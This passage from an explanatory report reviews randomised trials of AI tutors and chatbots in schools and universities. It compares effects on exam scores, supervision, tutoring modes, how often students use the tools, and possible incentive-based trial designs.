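Students had little reason to save effort, because two supervisors watched each room and nobody could leave until 50 minutes after the session began. Students in the AI group spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. In the Chinese county, by contrast, pupils who finished their homework early could do something else with the time.

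But supervision cannot be the whole explanation, because the Turkish pupils also had staff in the room and a fixed amount of time. The rewards were also similar, since both studies rewarded the work students did with AI and the tests they took without it. Middlebury students earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer and each point on their essays. There were thirty prizes of $100, so each ticket was worth less than about a dollar.

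The difference may come from the tasks. A pupil who pastes a mathematics problem into a chatbot and copies the answer misses the practice she needs for the exam. But a student who asks it to explain gene editing may learn facts she needs for a test, even if she writes less of her essay herself. The Middlebury students were also older and had volunteered for a study of learning. These explanations are tentative because no trial has tested both tasks with the same students.

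### Trials at Harvard and in Nigeria

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course with fewer than 200 students. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor, which the course staff had designed to lead students through problems step by step. Students learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, in less time. This was a demanding comparison because the class used active learning, in which students solve problems together instead of just listening to a lecture. But the trial covered only two topics and tested students right after each lesson, so it shows that students can learn from an AI tutor at home, but not whether they would keep using it properly for a whole year.

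In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied after-school English lessons in which secondary school pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Teachers chose the activities and guided the pupils, who came twice a week for six weeks. Pupils with a place in the programme scored about 0.3 SD higher on a test of English, AI knowledge and computer skills, and also did better in their ordinary school English exam. The comparison pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from additional hours with a teacher rather than the chatbot.

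The table compares the conditions in the four trials.

| Trial | Who chose the tool | Who supervised | Why students had reason to try | Effect on tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Researchers | Teachers and research staff | Marks for practice and exam | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, hint version | Researchers and teachers | Teachers and research staff | Marks for practice and exam | No clear effect |
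| Middlebury | Students, from any AI tool | Researchers | Lottery tickets for tests and essays | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Harvard | Course staff | Nobody, at home | The lessons were part of their course | More than double the learning from class |
| Nigeria | Researchers | Teachers | Better English for school exams | About +0.3 SD |

In every trial except Middlebury's, someone other than the students chose the tool. The results suggest that a teacher's involvement helps, as does *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies in mathematics. It found an average gain of 0.52 SD from generative AI. Gains were larger where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, and larger in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings than where students worked alone. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the review cannot show that the teachers caused the larger gains.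 The average may also overstate the gain from ordinary use. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 studies, not all in mathematics.

Supervision can also mean that a person checks what the AI writes. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. Pupils who received this help got the first question of the next unit right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Because every message went through a tutor, pupils also could not get the AI to do their work.

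### Tools designed by university teachers

The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), included 7,200 students, mostly in courses on applied statistics, data analysis and business mathematics. The researchers helped each instructor build whatever AI tool seemed best for the class, so the trial tested many tools rather than a single chatbot. Some instructors built coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others built practice tutors or simulated clients that students had to interview.

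The researchers randomly chose which classes would get their tools at once and which would wait a term. They compared how much the two groups' exam scores had changed since earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They estimated a gain of 0.32 SD from individual students' scores and 0.26 SD from class averages. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the confidence intervals run from about 0.02 to nearly 0.6 SD.

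This trial is the best evidence that a well-designed tool can raise exam scores while the rewards stay the same. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the comparison comes close to the choice universities face. The trial's length also makes it more convincing than a trial of one or two lessons.

It is weaker evidence of learning beyond the exam. The instructors knew what their exams usually covered and could build practice tools to match. The researchers excluded classes whose exams had changed meaningfully, but did not give students a separate audit test. Of students' comments on what they valued most about the tools, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation and 2% mentioned critical thinking. Some of the gain could therefore have come from students narrowing their study to the exam, though practising for a statistics exam also teaches statistics.

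Li and colleagues argue that their tools worked because instructors designed them for their own classes. That is plausible, but no class in the trial received a standard tool for comparison. Teachers also supplied the solutions and common mistakes for the Turkish hint version, yet it produced no gain. The gains in the new trial may instead have come from instructors putting more work into their courses while they built the tools.

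Just over half of the instructors who used the tools described uneven use among students. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once", and another saw use increase as deadlines approached. Instructors also could not always control the tools. One rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot kept answering the discussion questions for students. Across the trial, measures of engagement, such as attendance and homework completion, did not change.

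### Advice before a high-stakes exam

In Chile, three emails seem to have had as much effect as some specially built tools. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot for a required econometrics course at a selective university, using ten semesters of lecture notes, exercises and exams. All students could use it, and about 300 took part in each of two trials, one before the midterm and one before the final.

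Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of students received emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. The share who had used it rose from 51% to 62%, but their exam results did not clearly improve. Before the final, a new random half received emails with instructions to treat the chatbot as a tutor, ask it for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, and check its answers. This group scored about 0.2 SD higher than the others, and 77% of them passed the exam, compared with 65% of the others.

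Students had to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree, so both halves of the class had a strong reason to do well in the final. The advice helped anyway, which suggests that some students had not known how best to use the chatbot. The business students' exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, and their gain came only from the written ones, which makes simple exam technique a less likely explanation.

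The emails may also have worked by reminding students to study. Students who received them used the chatbot about 40% more often and also reported more tutor-style use, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of using the chatbot as a tutor from the effect of using it more. It is also unclear whether the same advice would have worked before the midterm, when less was at stake.

### When few students use the tool as intended

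Long before chatbots, education companies faced another problem, which was that few students used their products as recommended. In a 2024 essay, Laurence Holt of the XQ Institute, an American education organisation, called this "the 5 percent problem". Studies of online mathematics programs often reported good results for students who used them as recommended, but only about 5% of students with access did so. The rest gained little or nothing.

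In one study Holt discusses, students who used the Khan Academy practice website for the recommended time gained about 0.26 SD. If 5% of a class gains that much and nobody else gains anything, the class average rises by

0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013 SD

which is too small for a teacher to notice. Even this may be too optimistic, because students who practise every week without much prompting are probably more motivated than their classmates and might have improved anyway.

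In Indian trials of a program called Mindspark, adults organised the practice. The program tests what a child already knows and sets exercises at that level. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian (2019) held a lottery for free places at after-school centres in Delhi. Children had six sessions a week, each divided between the software and small-group teaching. Over about four and a half months, lottery winners gained 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi on the researchers' tests, though they attended little more than half the sessions.

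Yet their marks in school mathematics exams did not clearly improve. Many of the children were several years behind, so the software taught them material from earlier grades that their school exams no longer covered. They learned a good deal without a clear rise in their exam marks, which is the opposite of score inflation. A child who wanted only a higher mark in the next exam would have had little reason to use Mindspark.

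The Delhi trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the teaching. In a later trial by Muralidharan and Singh in Rajasthan, government schools used Mindspark during the school day. Pupils gained about 0.2 SD in both subjects over 18 months, so after-school teaching does not seem to have been essential. In both trials, children used the program at set times and did not have to decide each evening whether to open it.

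About 80% of the Chinese pupils started using AI chatbots without any encouragement. But versions built to teach could still run into Holt's problem of low use, because a student who wants to finish her homework can get the answer faster from an ordinary chatbot.

### Tutoring modes when a plain chatbot is one click away

OpenAI introduced a study mode in ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic and Google offer similar features. Study mode asks questions and works towards the answer with the student, but only "when you turn it on" (Aguirre, *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*). The student can turn it off at any point and ask for the answer.

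OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in two subjects. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to it scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources without AI. In neuroscience there was no clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. The trial did not compare study mode with plain ChatGPT, and students were taking part in a study rather than choosing the feature at home.

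Little evidence shows how many students choose such modes. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported that OpenAI aimed to publish usage data, but the company does not seem to have released the share of students who use study mode. The article also quoted an instructional designer who warned that students under deadline pressure might opt out.

Studies of other tools offer some clues:

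| Study | What students could choose | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics students in Chile | A course chatbot or general AI tools | Before the final, 49% of those without the emails had used the course chatbot and 95% had used general tools |
| Programming students | An assigned AI assistant or another chatbot | 23% used another chatbot if theirs asked questions and had the full problem, compared with 9 to 15% in the other groups |
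| Physics students | An AI-supported worked example or an ordinary one | Few chose the AI version, although they had rated it well |
| Computer science students | A course assistant's general, homework or practice mode | 54% of conversations were in homework mode, and practice mode was less popular |

The Chilean figures give the clearest comparison, although students could use both kinds of tool and many had not heard of the course chatbot. The programming results, from *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), could be due to chance, since the 23% is only seven of 30 students, but they suggest that some students will look elsewhere if an assistant keeps asking questions. A questioning assistant that had not been given the problem was even more tedious, averaging 11 messages per problem, compared with four or five for the others.

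The ordinary worked example in the physics study, *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), showed the complete solution at once. The researchers suggest that students weighed the effort each version took against its immediate usefulness, but the study did not measure this. Either way, students' praise for a teaching tool is poor evidence that they will choose it later.

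The course assistant in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) was designed to recognise homework questions automatically and withhold direct answers. Students did not have to choose the harder mode themselves, whereas with study mode they do. They could still take the question to another chatbot, so this kind of default works best for students who do not look for a way around it.

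The Turkish results give a rough idea of how much such choices matter. Suppose that every pupil uses AI at home, that the hint version does no harm and that the plain chatbot lowers exam scores by 17%. The average score then falls by 8.5% if half of the pupils choose hints, and by about 16% if only 5% do, compared with 17% if there were no hint version. The pupils who choose hints may also be those who would have used a plain chatbot carefully, in which case the hint version would help even less.

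The tutoring modes could improve. *TeachLM* (2025) describes informal tests of the modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which all three spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to learn. Better questions might make tutoring more useful and less tiresome, but it would still be quicker for students to ask for the answer.

### Trials that vary the reward

These trials changed the tool, the advice or the supervision. None randomly changed how much homework or exams counted while giving students the same AI tool, and no published trial seems to have done so. Contractor and Reyes leave the design of incentives to future research. The closest evidence comes from courses that changed their rules for everyone, such as the physics courses at MIT and the economics course at Brown, but other things changed in those courses too.

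In a follow-up to the Turkish trial, researchers could give every class the plain chatbot, then randomly make practice worth 10% of the combined mark in some classes and 50% in others. The table shows how copying would change that mark if the effects were the same as in the Turkish trial.

| Share of the mark from practice | Gain from practice | Loss from the exam | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
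| 10% | +1.4 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| 50% | +6.9 | −2.7 | +4.2 |

Pupils who wanted the highest scores and understood these effects would copy in the second group of classes but not the first. If pupils asked for answers equally often in both, wanting higher marks could not be the main reason. They might be saving effort, or they might not realise that copying lowers their exam scores. Telling half the classes in each group about the original results beforehand would help to separate these two explanations, and the researchers in the Chinese county proposed something similar for pupils there.
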